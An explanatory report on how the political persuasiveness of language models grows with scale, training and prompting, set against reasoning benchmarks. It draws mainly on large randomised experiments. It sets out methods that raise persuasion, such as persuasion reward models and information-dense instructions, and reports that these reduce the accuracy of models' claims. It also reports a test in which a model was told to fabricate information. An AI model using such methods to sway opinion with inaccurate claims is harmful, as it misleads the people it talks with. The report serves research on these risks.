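# How AI persuasiveness and AI causal and scientific reasoning grow with scale

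## The two trends and how each is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. For years developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, and researchers call the resulting change in performance "scaling". In this report, persuasion is a model's ability to change what people think through the text it produces, and reasoning is its ability to work out correct answers to problems in mathematics, science, and cause and effect.

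As language models have grown, their reasoning scores have climbed much more steeply than their persuasiveness. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models of early 2024 were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of causal reasoning, reports that the smallest model of one family answered 26% of the hardest type of question correctly, while the largest answered 61%. According to Heise's news article *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence initiated by governments, places the greatest recent progress in mathematics, programming and the natural sciences. The reason for the gap between persuasion and reasoning is not obvious, and any explanation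 has to begin with how each is measured, because researchers use very different methods for the two.

### How a persuasion experiment works

A message persuades only if it changes its readers' opinions, so researchers have to recruit readers and ask them what they think, rather than score the message against an answer key. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that no test on the model alone can reliably replace this survey.

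In their own experiment, for example, they recruited 25,982 American adults online in April and May 2024. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups and to one of ten policy positions, such as that the United States should abolish the electoral college. 75% of participants read a message by one of 24 language models, 5% read a message by a human writer, and the remaining 20%, the control group, read nothing. The messages were 150 to 250 words long and were what researchers call static messages, which participants read once and cannot reply to. All participants then answered four questions about the assigned position on a scale from 0 to 100.

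The persuasive effect is the average agreement among people who read a message minus the average agreement in the control group, in percentage points (pp). If readers average 56 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 6 pp. The researchers can attribute this difference to the message because they assigned people to the groups at random. Random assignment should make the groups similar in politics, age and anything else that affects their opinions, apart from small chance differences.

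An effect of 6 pp is an average across readers, and does not mean that six people in a hundred changed sides. Every reader might have moved by six points, or one in eight might have moved by 48 points while the others did not move.

Opinions vary so much from person to person that a gap of one or two points between two models is hard to detect, which is why the samples are so large. Even so, some models had few readers. Under the assignment probabilities that Hackenburg and colleagues set, each of the 14 smallest models had only about 350 readers, spread over ten issues, while each of the two leading commercial models had about 2,400. The trend across all 24 models is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one small model.

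The scale can also limit the measured effect, since a participant who starts at 95 can rise by at most five points, however good the argument. To avoid distorted results, the team chose issues on which earlier research had found moderate average opinions among both Democrats and Republicans, and on which people's views had measurably shifted before.

Later experiments replaced the static message with a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults exchanged two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a given position, and rated their agreement before and after. The effect is still measured against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The earlier rating mainly makes the estimate more precise.

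### How a reasoning test works

A reasoning test is a fixed set of questions with known answers. People have to write and check the questions, but they aren't needed to run the test. Every model answers the same questions, and its accuracy is the percentage it gets right.

METER consists of 4,145 short passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. Each question has five options and one correct answer, so blind guessing would earn about 20%, and the smallest model's 26% was not far above chance. The wrong options contradict the passage, add claims it doesn't support, swap cause and effect, or repeat true statements from the passage that have no causal bearing on the question. The last kind is meant to catch models that only look for an option matching the text. Li and colleagues also gave the test to people, who scored between 91% and 96% depending on the type of question.

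Tests like this are easy to repeat, and their scores can be compared directly between old and new models. They have two well-known weaknesses. The first is that a model may have seen the questions, or the texts behind them, during training, so a correct answer may reflect memory rather than reasoning. Li and colleagues tried to limit this by showing pairs of events to three advanced models without the passage and keeping only the pairs in which none of the models saw a causal link. They concede that they cannot rule the problem out. The second weakness is saturation. Once the best models score close to 100%, the test can no longer measure differences in their ability.

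METER's three types of question come from the ladder of causation, computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme for sorting causal questions into three levels.

- Association: do people who drink coffee in the evening sleep worse than people who do not?
- Intervention: if someone gave up evening coffee, would she sleep better?
- Counterfactual: she drank coffee at nine last night and lay awake; would she have slept if she had not drunk it?

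Records of many people's habits can show whether coffee and sleep are associated. They can mislead about the effect of an intervention, because people who work late may drink more coffee and also sleep less because of the work. Answering the counterfactual question requires knowing both how coffee affects sleep and what else was going on that night. Pearl framed his levels for data and probabilities, and Li and colleagues adapt them to written passages. They replace association with what they call causal discovery, which means identifying which event in a passage caused which. A high score at that level shows skill in reading causal language but is little evidence of skill with statistics.

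A persuasion experiment answers an intervention question about what happens to people's opinions if they read a given message. Researchers randomly assign participants to models, so the experiment can show that one model's messages moved readers more than another's. But we can only infer that size caused the difference, because model size isn't randomly assigned, and large and small models may differ in other ways too.

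### What "scale" can mean

Developers build a model in stages and can put more resources into any of them. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The open models in the static-message experiment ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The developers of the two commercial models had not disclosed those models' sizes.

During pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts its parameters so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) more accurately. Effective compute is an estimate of how many arithmetic operations pre-training took, based on the size of the model and the amount of text. For nearly all the models of known size in the conversation study, the listed figure is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

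Models can rank quite differently by size than by effective compute. Training Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Training Qwen1.5-32B, which has four times as many parameters, on only 4 trillion tokens took about 7.7 × 10²³. On a chart of persuasion, the two models are far apart along the horizontal axis if it shows size, but very close together if it shows effective compute. The static-message study used size, and the conversation study used effective compute.

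After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers shape how it answers by showing it examples of good answers, or by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards those with higher scores. Their choices at this stage can change a model's behaviour without adding parameters, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave all 22 open models in the static-message study the same post-training, with the same 10,000 examples. They could not do this for the two commercial models.

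Reasoning training is a form of post-training that uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises, and the training strengthens the approaches that led to correct answers. A reasoning-trained model typically writes out long intermediate working before answering.

That working requires computation every time someone uses the model. This is called inference compute, as opposed to training compute. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, distinguishes reasoning training, which teaches a model better techniques, from added inference compute, which lets it work longer on a given problem. In practice, the two tend to occur together. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes an industry shift from scaling up pre-training compute to scaling up inference compute.

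A reasoning-trained model from 2026 may differ from an ordinary 2023 model in size, training text, post-training and inference compute. The static-message experiment tried to vary size while holding as much else as possible constant. Someone who says that reasoning improves with scale and persuasion hardly does may therefore mean a different kind of scale in each case.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

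Much of the evidence takes the form of logarithmic scaling, in which each tenfold increase in size or compute adds the same amount to the outcome. In an invented example, a model with 1 billion parameters has a persuasive effect of 4 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in size adds 2 percentage points. The effect in percentage points is then 4 + 2 × log₁₀(N), where N is the number of parameters in billions.

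| Parameters (billions) | Persuasive effect (pp) | Gain over the row above (pp) | Gain per added billion parameters (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | – | – |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 8 | 2 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.0022 |

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000. The effect rises by 2 pp at every step, so the points lie on a straight line. On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal amounts. The first three models fall within the first tenth of the chart, where the curve rises by 4 pp. It rises by only 2 pp over the other nine tenths, which makes progress look as though it has almost stopped.

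"Steady gains per tenfold increase" and "sharply diminishing returns" can describe the same results, the first on a logarithmic axis and the second on a linear one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) first reported the static-message study in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. The version published a year later has diminishing returns in its title and plots the results on both kinds of axis.

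A curve that flattens on an ordinary axis may still have no upper limit. The formula in the example never stops rising, and it would give 12 pp for a model with 10,000 billion parameters. If there were a maximum, the line would bend on the logarithmic axis as well.

The two studies also use different units. The static-message study reports its slope per unit of the natural logarithm, or per increase in size by a factor of about 2.7, while the conversation study reports gains per tenfold increase in compute. The example's slope of 2 pp per tenfold increase is the same as 0.87 pp per natural-log unit.

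Reasoning scores, like persuasion, can follow a logarithmic curve. Ord plots scores on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, against the number of tokens a reasoning-trained model writes. The points form a straight line when the token axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in score requires multiplying the number of tokens by the same factor. The puzzle concerns how steep the curves are and what the horizontal axis of each chart measures.

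### The rival explanations

One possible explanation is that people can be moved only so far on a political question, so past a certain level of skill, better persuaders stop producing larger effects. In their conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories of communication that propose hard psychological limits of this sort. On this view, the models may well have improved even though they don't change listeners' opinions more than before.

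Another hypothesis, capability divergence, is that persuasive skill and reasoning skill are different abilities that respond differently to scale and training. A model could then become far better at mathematics without its political arguments becoming much more persuasive, even if listeners could still be persuaded much further.

The remaining possible explanation is that the gap comes from differences in training and measurement. Developers have trained models intensively on problems with checkable answers, whereas the static-message study used models with no special training in persuasion. Studies of persuasion and reasoning also vary different things and report results in different units. If this explanation is right, post-training a model for persuasion should make it more persuasive without making it larger. That could not happen if there were a firm limit on how far people can be persuaded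 and current models had already reached it.

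## Persuasion experiments that vary model size

Two large experiments, one with static messages and one with conversations, found that larger models persuaded people more. It is less clear how fast persuasion rises with scale and whether it is levelling off among the largest models, because the answers depend heavily on a few commercial systems whose sizes are not public.

### Static messages from 24 models

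To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues chose their 22 open models from five families: Pythia, Qwen-1.5, Llama-2, Yi and Falcon. A family is a set of models one developer releases in several sizes, usually with the same architecture and nearly the same training text, so its members differ mainly in number of parameters. The team also added two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

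The shared post-training could have limited the open models' persuasiveness, since it used only 10,000 examples, far fewer than a large company would use. The team checked this in a pilot study with 2,325 participants. They post-trained three versions of Llama-2-7B, each on a sample from a different public dataset, and compared them with Meta's own post-trained version. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, so the light post-training probably did not make the open models less persuasive, at least at that size.

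Each model wrote three messages on each of ten policy positions, 720 messages in total. The positions included a work requirement for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), tighter border restrictions and voting rights for convicted felons. Each of the three messages came from a differently worded instruction, to reduce the effect of any one wording. For comparison, the team used ten messages by human writers, one per position, that had persuaded people in an earlier experiment.

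The researchers first estimated the effect of each message against the control group, adjusting for readers' party, ideology and political knowledge. They then fitted a straight line relating those effects to the natural logarithm of model size, allowing individual messages, models and issues to vary around it. The average effect was 5.77 pp (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48), and the slope was 1.26 pp per unit of the natural logarithm (0.65 to 1.87). These figures match those in the 2024 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues.

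The journal article describes 5.77 pp as the effect of a model of average size, 37.9 billion parameters. But the team centred the logarithm of size, and because the sizes are so unequal, the average logarithm corresponds to a model much smaller than that. It is safer to treat 5.77 pp as typical of the whole sample than as the effect at one size.

### What the slope means in practice

Doublings and tenfold increases are easier to picture than units of the natural logarithm. Multiplying a model's size by *k* adds ln(*k*) units, so the expected gain is 1.26 × ln(*k*):

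- For a doubling, ln(2) is 0.693, and the gain is 1.26 × 0.693 = 0.87 pp.
- For a tenfold increase, ln(10) is 2.303, and the gain is 1.26 × 2.303 = 2.90 pp.

Converting the ends of the confidence interval in the same way gives 1.5 to 4.3 pp per tenfold increase.

A gain of 2.9 pp is half the average effect in the study. That seems large given Hackenburg and colleagues' conclusion that the leading models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. They based this conclusion more on comparisons between individual models than on the fitted line. For example, messages from Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, were not significantly less persuasive than those from the two commercial models. The team assumed that each commercial model had 300 billion parameters, and the fitted line implies a gap of 4.7 pp between those two sizes.

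Such comparisons are imprecise, because only about 350 people read messages by Qwen1.5-7B. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points (an assumption, not a figure from the study), the margin of error on the gap is about ±3 pp. The data would then be evidence against a gap of 4.7 pp, but a gap of 2 pp could easily go undetected. A few of the 14 small models will also do better than the trend by luck, and these are the ones likely to be picked as examples.

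After accounting for model size, most of the remaining variation in persuasive effect came from individual messages. The estimated standard deviation was 3.4 pp across messages and about 1 pp across models.

### Whether the curve levels off

The 1.26 slope does not in itself imply a ceiling. To test whether the relationship curved, Hackenburg and colleagues added a quadratic and then a cubic term to the linear model. Neither term significantly improved the prediction of persuasiveness. The main result also held when they allowed for differences between model families, and when they left out the smallest model, Pythia-70M, whose messages were often incoherent.

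They then tried several other curves in an analysis they had not preregistered. The table compares the curves by AIC, which measures fit with a penalty for complexity (lower is better). The last column also gives the average error when they predicted each model's result from a curve fitted to the other models.

| Curve | AIC above the best curve | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0 | 1.40 |
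| Logistic | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear (the straight line above) | 9.4 | 1.47 |
| Power law | 11.3 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 95.4 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve fits best by AIC. It is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis, with a floor for very small models and a ceiling for very large ones. When the team extended it beyond 300 billion parameters, it predicted that a model with 3 trillion would be less than 1 percentage point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and that a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. The power law predicted gains of perhaps as much as 5 points. Extending the straight line over the same range gives gains of 2.9 points for the tenfold increase in size and 5.8 points for the hundredfold increase.

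The forecast depends on which curve is right, and all the curves except saturating growth fit the existing data almost equally well. Only the two commercial models in the sample have more than 72 billion parameters. The team used 300 billion as a cautious lower bound for their size, but unconfirmed reports put it at around 1.7 trillion. With the higher figure, the same persuasive effects correspond to larger models, so the curve looks flatter and the S-shaped curves fit even better. The levelling-off is plausible, but the evidence for it relies on two commercial models that also had different post-training from all the others.

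The researchers estimate a ceiling of roughly 12 percentage points, averaged over the issues. They expect it to apply to single messages from models with no persuasion training and no information about the reader, and they say that models trained to persuade could exceed it.

### Differences between issues

The effect of size varied considerably across issues. On affirmative action, Hackenburg and colleagues found a small average effect that hardly grew with size. On the privatisation of veterans' healthcare, the average effect was much larger and rose more steeply. The estimated standard deviation of the slope across issues was 0.87 pp per natural-log unit of model size. If slopes follow a bell curve, about two thirds of issues would have slopes between 0.39 and 2.13, or 0.9 to 4.9 pp per tenfold increase in size. That range is rough because the study covered only ten issues.

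One possible explanation for this is that people are hard to persuade on some issues, such as familiar and divisive ones, so a better writer gains little there. The preprint offers another, that model size has a similar proportional effect on every issue. For example, doubling a model's size might add 1 pp on an issue where messages have large effects and 0.5 pp on an issue where they have small ones, and both gains could be the same share of the issue's average effect. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. The estimated correlation between an issue's average effect and its slope is 0.35, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.86.

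### The task-completion explanation

If larger models persuade more because they argue better, still larger ones might go on improving. If they do so because small models often fail to produce a usable message, the advantage should run out once every message is usable. Hackenburg and colleagues explored this question after the main analysis. They measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and use of moral and emotional language. They also gave it a task-completion score from 0 to 3, with one point for each of the following:

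- The message is legible, with mostly correct spelling, punctuation and grammar.
- It is about the assigned issue.
- It argues for the assigned side.

Two authors scored 200 messages independently and agreed on 581 of 600 judgements. GPT-4 matched the final human scores 96% of the time, so the team used it to score the full set. Its agreement was lowest, at 91.5%, on whether a message argued for the right side.

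Of all these features, only task completion significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and the two commercial models had perfect scores. The team then added the score to their main analysis to test whether larger models still persuade more than smaller ones that complete the task equally well. The slope for size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while the score remained a significant predictor.

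One would expect this pattern if task completion were a mediator, meaning a step in the causal chain from model size to persuasion, but other causal structures could also produce it. The experimenters observed both model size and the task-completion score rather than assigning them at random. Larger models may have improved at several things at once, such as choosing better arguments, in which case the score would be a proxy for whatever the team did not measure. Size and score also rise together across the 24 models, which leaves little information for separating their effects. Finally, because the scale stops at 3, it cannot distinguish an adequate message from an excellent one.

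The preprint's abstract says that task completion appears to account for the advantage of larger models. The published abstract is more cautious and calls it a "potential mediator". A news article from Bocconi University, where one of the authors works, presents the explanation as settled.

If the explanation is right, the 1.26 slope mostly reflects models learning to carry out an assignment. It would then be weak evidence about whether skill in argument grows with size, and it would not show that readers had reached their limit. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a 200-word message may also leave a more capable model little room to use its abilities. A conversation leaves more room because the model can respond to the person's objections.

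### Conversations and training compute

In their conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models across more than four orders of magnitude of effective compute. They left out every version they had trained specifically to persuade. Some of the 17 were open models that they had post-trained identically on 100,000 examples of ordinary dialogue. The others had their developers' own post-training, which differs between companies and is mostly secret.

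Multiplying the study's gains per tenfold increase in compute by log₁₀(2), or 0.301, gives the gains per doubling. The table lists the results beside those for static messages.

| Models | Measure of scale | Gain per doubling (pp) | Gain per tenfold increase (pp) | 95% interval for the tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static messages, all models | Parameters | 0.87 | 2.90 | 1.50 to 4.31 |
| Conversations, all models | Compute | 0.48 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
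| Conversations, identical post-training | Compute | 0.55 | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Conversations, developers' post-training | Compute | 0.10 | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The estimate of 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in effective compute is the least confounded of the conversation results, because the models behind it had identical post-training and the companies' different methods cannot distort it. The largest of these models has about 5,000 times the effective compute of the smallest, so the fitted line puts them about 6.8 pp apart, a substantial difference by the standards of persuasion research. In the preprint of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that a flexible curve did not predict the results better than a straight line on the logarithmic axis, for the full set of models or for either group. They found no clear sign of a ceiling within the range they tested.

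Among models post-trained by their developers, the relation between compute and persuasion was much weaker. xAI's Grok-3 had an estimated twelve times the training compute of GPT-4o. Based on the slope for all models, it would be about 1.7 pp more persuasive than GPT-4o. Its effect was 9.05 pp, well below the 11.76 pp for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, with more than five times GPT-4o's estimated compute, was also less persuasive than that version, at 10.51 pp.

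The interval for this group, −1.18 to 1.85, includes both zero and the slope for all models, so this result alone does not establish that scale has stopped mattering for commercial models. A direct comparison suggests that the two groups' slopes differ by 1.39 pp per tenfold increase, although the interval for that difference, 0.11 to 2.72, only narrowly excludes zero. Persuasion may be levelling off at the largest scales, or differences in post-training may be obscuring the effect of compute.

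This uncertainty also affects the study's forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues predict that a model with ten times the compute of the leading models of early 2025 would be 1.59 pp more persuasive, and a model with a hundred times the compute 3.19 pp more. Added to their baseline of 10.6 pp, these gains give predicted effects of about 12.2 and 13.8 pp. Both predictions use the slope for all models, while the slope for commercial models alone, taken at face value, would give gains of only 0.3 and 0.6 pp. Even the larger predicted gain is smaller than the 3.50 pp difference between two versions of GPT-4o in a direct comparison, where the known difference was in post-training.

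### Why the two slopes are hard to compare

The table's slopes for static messages and conversations measure different amounts of scaling, so the higher slope for static messages doesn't show that size matters more for them. The static-message slope is 2.90 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, while the conversation slopes are 1.59 and 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in effective compute, which also depends on the amount of training text. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on the same amount of text, compute rises tenfold, and the 1.83 slope implies a gain of 1.83 pp. If the developer also uses ten times as much text, compute rises a hundredfold, and the implied gain is 3.66 pp.

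Models with similar parameter counts can differ widely in training compute. Qwen1.5-7B has 7 billion parameters and Llama3-8B has 8 billion, but Llama3-8B was trained on nearly four times as much text, with more than four times the compute. The parameter slope from the static-message study implies that Llama3-8B would be 0.2 pp more persuasive, while the compute slope for identically post-trained models implies a 1.2 pp difference.

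Among the identically post-trained models in the conversation study, the largest has 810 times as many parameters as the smallest. As a rough conversion, spreading the predicted 6.8 pp over that range gives about 2.3 pp per tenfold increase in parameters. This is closer to the static-message figure of 2.9 pp and well inside its confidence interval.

The remaining gap could have several causes. The static-message sample goes down to 70 million parameters, where models often failed to write a usable message, and including such models steepens the line. The conversation sample starts at 500 million. The studies also differ in country, political issues and post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversations could benefit more from scale than static messages do. This holds when compared with the log-logistic forecast for static messages, which was under 1 pp for a tenfold increase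 in size, but not when compared with the straight-line slope of 2.9 pp.

Compute is also not obviously the better measure. In the static-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the number of training tokens as a predictor, and it was far worse than the number of parameters.

### What these experiments leave open

The experiments are least informative about the largest models, which matter most for any forecast. The static-message study includes two of them, and the team had to assume their sizes. The conversation study includes a few more, but their scale is also estimated. The figures for GPT-4o and Grok-3 come from the research organisation Epoch AI. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues multiplied Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, because industry insiders had suggested that ratio. Errors in these estimates can distort the slope relating scale to persuasiveness, especially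 when it depends on so few models.

The static-message study also can't fully separate the effect of size from that of post-training, because the two models above 72 billion parameters were commercial products with their own post-training. If that training made them less persuasive, the true effect of size is steeper than the published one. Hackenburg and colleagues think this is unlikely, because both models complied with every request and suppressing persuasion would probably have damaged related skills such as creative writing. The later GPT-4o result weakens their argument, because it suggests that post-training can change persuasiveness considerably without causing any refusals. Post-training could equally have made the two models more persuasive, in which case the published slope is too steep.

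Unrepresentative samples are less of a problem for the slopes than for the absolute effects. Both teams recruited paid volunteers through the online platform Prolific. The American sample overrepresented liberals, Democrats and women. If those groups are easier to persuade, this would probably inflate every model's measured persuasiveness by a similar amount. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the British sample to match the census by age, sex and education and got essentially the same results.

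The effect of paying participants for their attention is harder to correct for. They had to read the message or stay for at least two turns of conversation, whereas people outside an experiment can ignore a political argument, so absolute effects would be smaller there. The effect of scale could also change, because a more capable model might be better at keeping people interested, and an experiment that pays for attention measures at most part of that advantage.

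Covering more models would require many more participants. It would be cheaper to replace them with a language model that plays a voter and reports its opinion before and after an argument, but these simulated listeners provide weaker evidence about scale. They have no opinions formed by experience, and a reported change may reflect only a tendency to agree with the most recent text. They may also respond more strongly to the style of models trained on similar data. If measured persuasiveness rises with model size, the cause could therefore be that larger models write in a way that suits the simulated listener, and if it stays flat, the simulation could be insensitive to good arguments. Either result would need confirmation from people before it could count as evidence for or against a limit on human persuasion.

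## Persuasion experiments that vary training, prompting and reasoning

In the conversation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults talked with 19 models about 707 political positions across three experiments. Besides scale, the team varied the format of the exchange, the model's training, and the instructions and personal details they gave it. Several of these changes raised the persuasive effect by more than the forecast gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

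| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Persuasion reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to provide information instead of a basic instruction | 2.29 |
| Ten times the compute (forecast, for comparison) | 1.59 |
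| Persuasion reward model, developers' own models | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on successful dialogues, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |

Each gain has its own baseline, so adding up the rows would not give the effect of making every change at once.

### Format, instructions and personal details

Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, while others talked with the same model. The messages had effects of 6.1 pp for GPT-4o and 6.9 pp for GPT-4.5. The published article puts the advantage of conversation at 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, although the 41% doesn't quite fit the other figures, since GPT-4o's advantage of 2.94 pp is 48% of 6.1. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so participants who had one probably saw much more text than those who read a message. Some of the advantage may come from the extra text rather than from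 the chance to reply.

The team also randomly assigned the model's instructions for each conversation. The basic instruction was just "Be as persuasive as you can". Others told the model to tell stories, to present the position in terms of the listener's moral values (moral reframing), or to draw out the listener's own experiences (deep canvassing). The most successful instruction told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. Its average effect was 10.60 pp, 27% more than the 8.34 pp for the basic instruction. The next-best instruction added only 1.37 pp over the basic one, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these results only show how well the techniques work when a language model uses them, and that people may use them more effectively.

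Personalisation, which means giving the model information about the listener, has caused much public concern. The study's simplest method gave the model the listener's initial rating and their written reasons for it. The team also fine-tuned models on dialogues that came with this information and nine demographic and political details, and trained a reward model on the same details. The average gain from personalisation was 0.43 pp (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), compared with an effect of 8.5 pp without it, and no method gained more than 1 pp.

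One reading is that people respond to much the same arguments, so choosing different ones for different people gains little. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate tailoring, because a model without personal details can still respond to what the other person writes during the conversation.

### Training a model to persuade

The team tested two ways of training models for persuasion, each on two open Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion.

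The first method was to fine-tune the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. This produced no reliable gain in persuasiveness. A possible reason is that some dialogues succeeded because the listener was easy to persuade, so the models learned to copy unexceptional persuasion.

The second method used a persuasion reward model, which works as follows:

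1. The team collected another 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people, along with the resulting changes in opinion.
2. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how far a reply would move the listener.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafts at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model scores them.
4. The listener sees only the reply with the highest score.

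This procedure selects among drafts without changing the persuading model's parameters, so it can only work if the drafts differ in persuasiveness and the reward model's scores track those differences. Suppose the drafts' true persuasiveness follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and has correlation ρ with the predicted scores. The best-scoring of 12 drafts will then be more persuasive than the average draft by about 1.63 × ρ × σ.

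That may explain why the reward model helped open models much more than commercial ones. On the open models it added 2.32 pp to a baseline of 7.3 pp, an increase of 32%. On the commercial models it made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 pp) and added 0.80 pp in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63 pp on a baseline of 9.8 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models produce more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also consider their results a lower bound, because all the drafts at a given turn followed the same instruction, so the reward model could not choose between, for example, a story and a list of facts.

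In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 pp. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.62 pp), whose estimated training compute was about 50 times larger. According to the abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness by "as much as 51%", a maximum that seems to refer to this case.

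The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is even larger, at 3.50 pp. At the study's slopes of 1.59 to 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need roughly 80 to 160 times the compute to gain that much from scale alone. The two versions are presumably equal in scale, but the researchers could not observe what OpenAI changed in post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training caused the difference.

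### All the changes together

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the persuasive effect of the best combination of model, instruction, personalisation and training. They identified the most persuasive combinations in one part of the data and measured their effect in another, because some combinations score well by luck and using the same data for both steps would exaggerate the effect. The estimated effect was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition. Among participants who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 pp, compared with 15.2 pp.

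This is more than the study's forecast of 13.8 pp for a hundredfold increase in compute, and above the team's estimated ceiling of roughly 12 pp for static messages. Developers can therefore make models considerably more persuasive at a given size, even if increasing size adds little. There may still be a limit on how far people can be persuaded, but for conversations of this kind it would have to be above 15.9 pp.

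### Information density as the proposed mechanism

The researchers attribute much of this to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims in about 91,000 conversations, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Models made the most claims when instructed to provide information. Under that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o averaged more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

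Across the instructions, information density and persuasive effect had an average correlation of 0.77, with a very wide interval (0.09 to 0.99) because there were few instructions to compare. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Across all the randomised conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the variability in persuasive effects, and 75% among developers' own models.

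Multiplying the number of extra claims by 0.30 pp gives a rough estimate of how much the mechanism can explain. In the most persuasive combinations, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, against 5.6 on average. The 16.9 extra claims correspond to about 5.1 pp, most of the 6.5 pp difference in persuasive effect. The reward model, however, led the open models to make only 1.15 more claims, which corresponds to about 0.35 pp of a 2.32 pp gain. It seems to have selected replies that were more persuasive for other reasons as well, perhaps because their claims were better chosen.

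The team randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so these figures don't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds. An instruction to provide facts also affects the length, tone and structure of what a model writes. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned followed the same pattern as the claim counts, which supports the explanation, but how much they learned wasn't randomised either.

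If the explanation is right, it may partly account for the small effect of model size. A fairly small model can already produce enough relevant claims to fill a ten-minute conversation, but whether it does depends heavily on its instructions and post-training.

### The loss of accuracy

The team also had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Among the models with identical post-training, larger ones were more accurate. But several of the changes that increased persuasion reduced accuracy.

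| Change | Persuasive effect (pp) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on successful dialogues, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Instruction to fabricate information, Llama3.1-405B | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

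The instruction to provide information also made the models' claims less accurate. With it, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the most persuasive combinations, 30.0% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

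Across all conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they had taken the total number of claims into account. They also tested directly whether false claims are more persuasive, as they might be if a model can invent evidence that fits its argument perfectly. They told Llama3.1-405B to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the standard information instruction (last row of the table). Persuasion did not rise, but the test is weak because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

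Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, similarly found in later experiments that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate also had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The loss of accuracy may therefore be a side effect of making so many claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the 2025 study with several universities, suggests in its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, that as a model makes more claims, it may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material.

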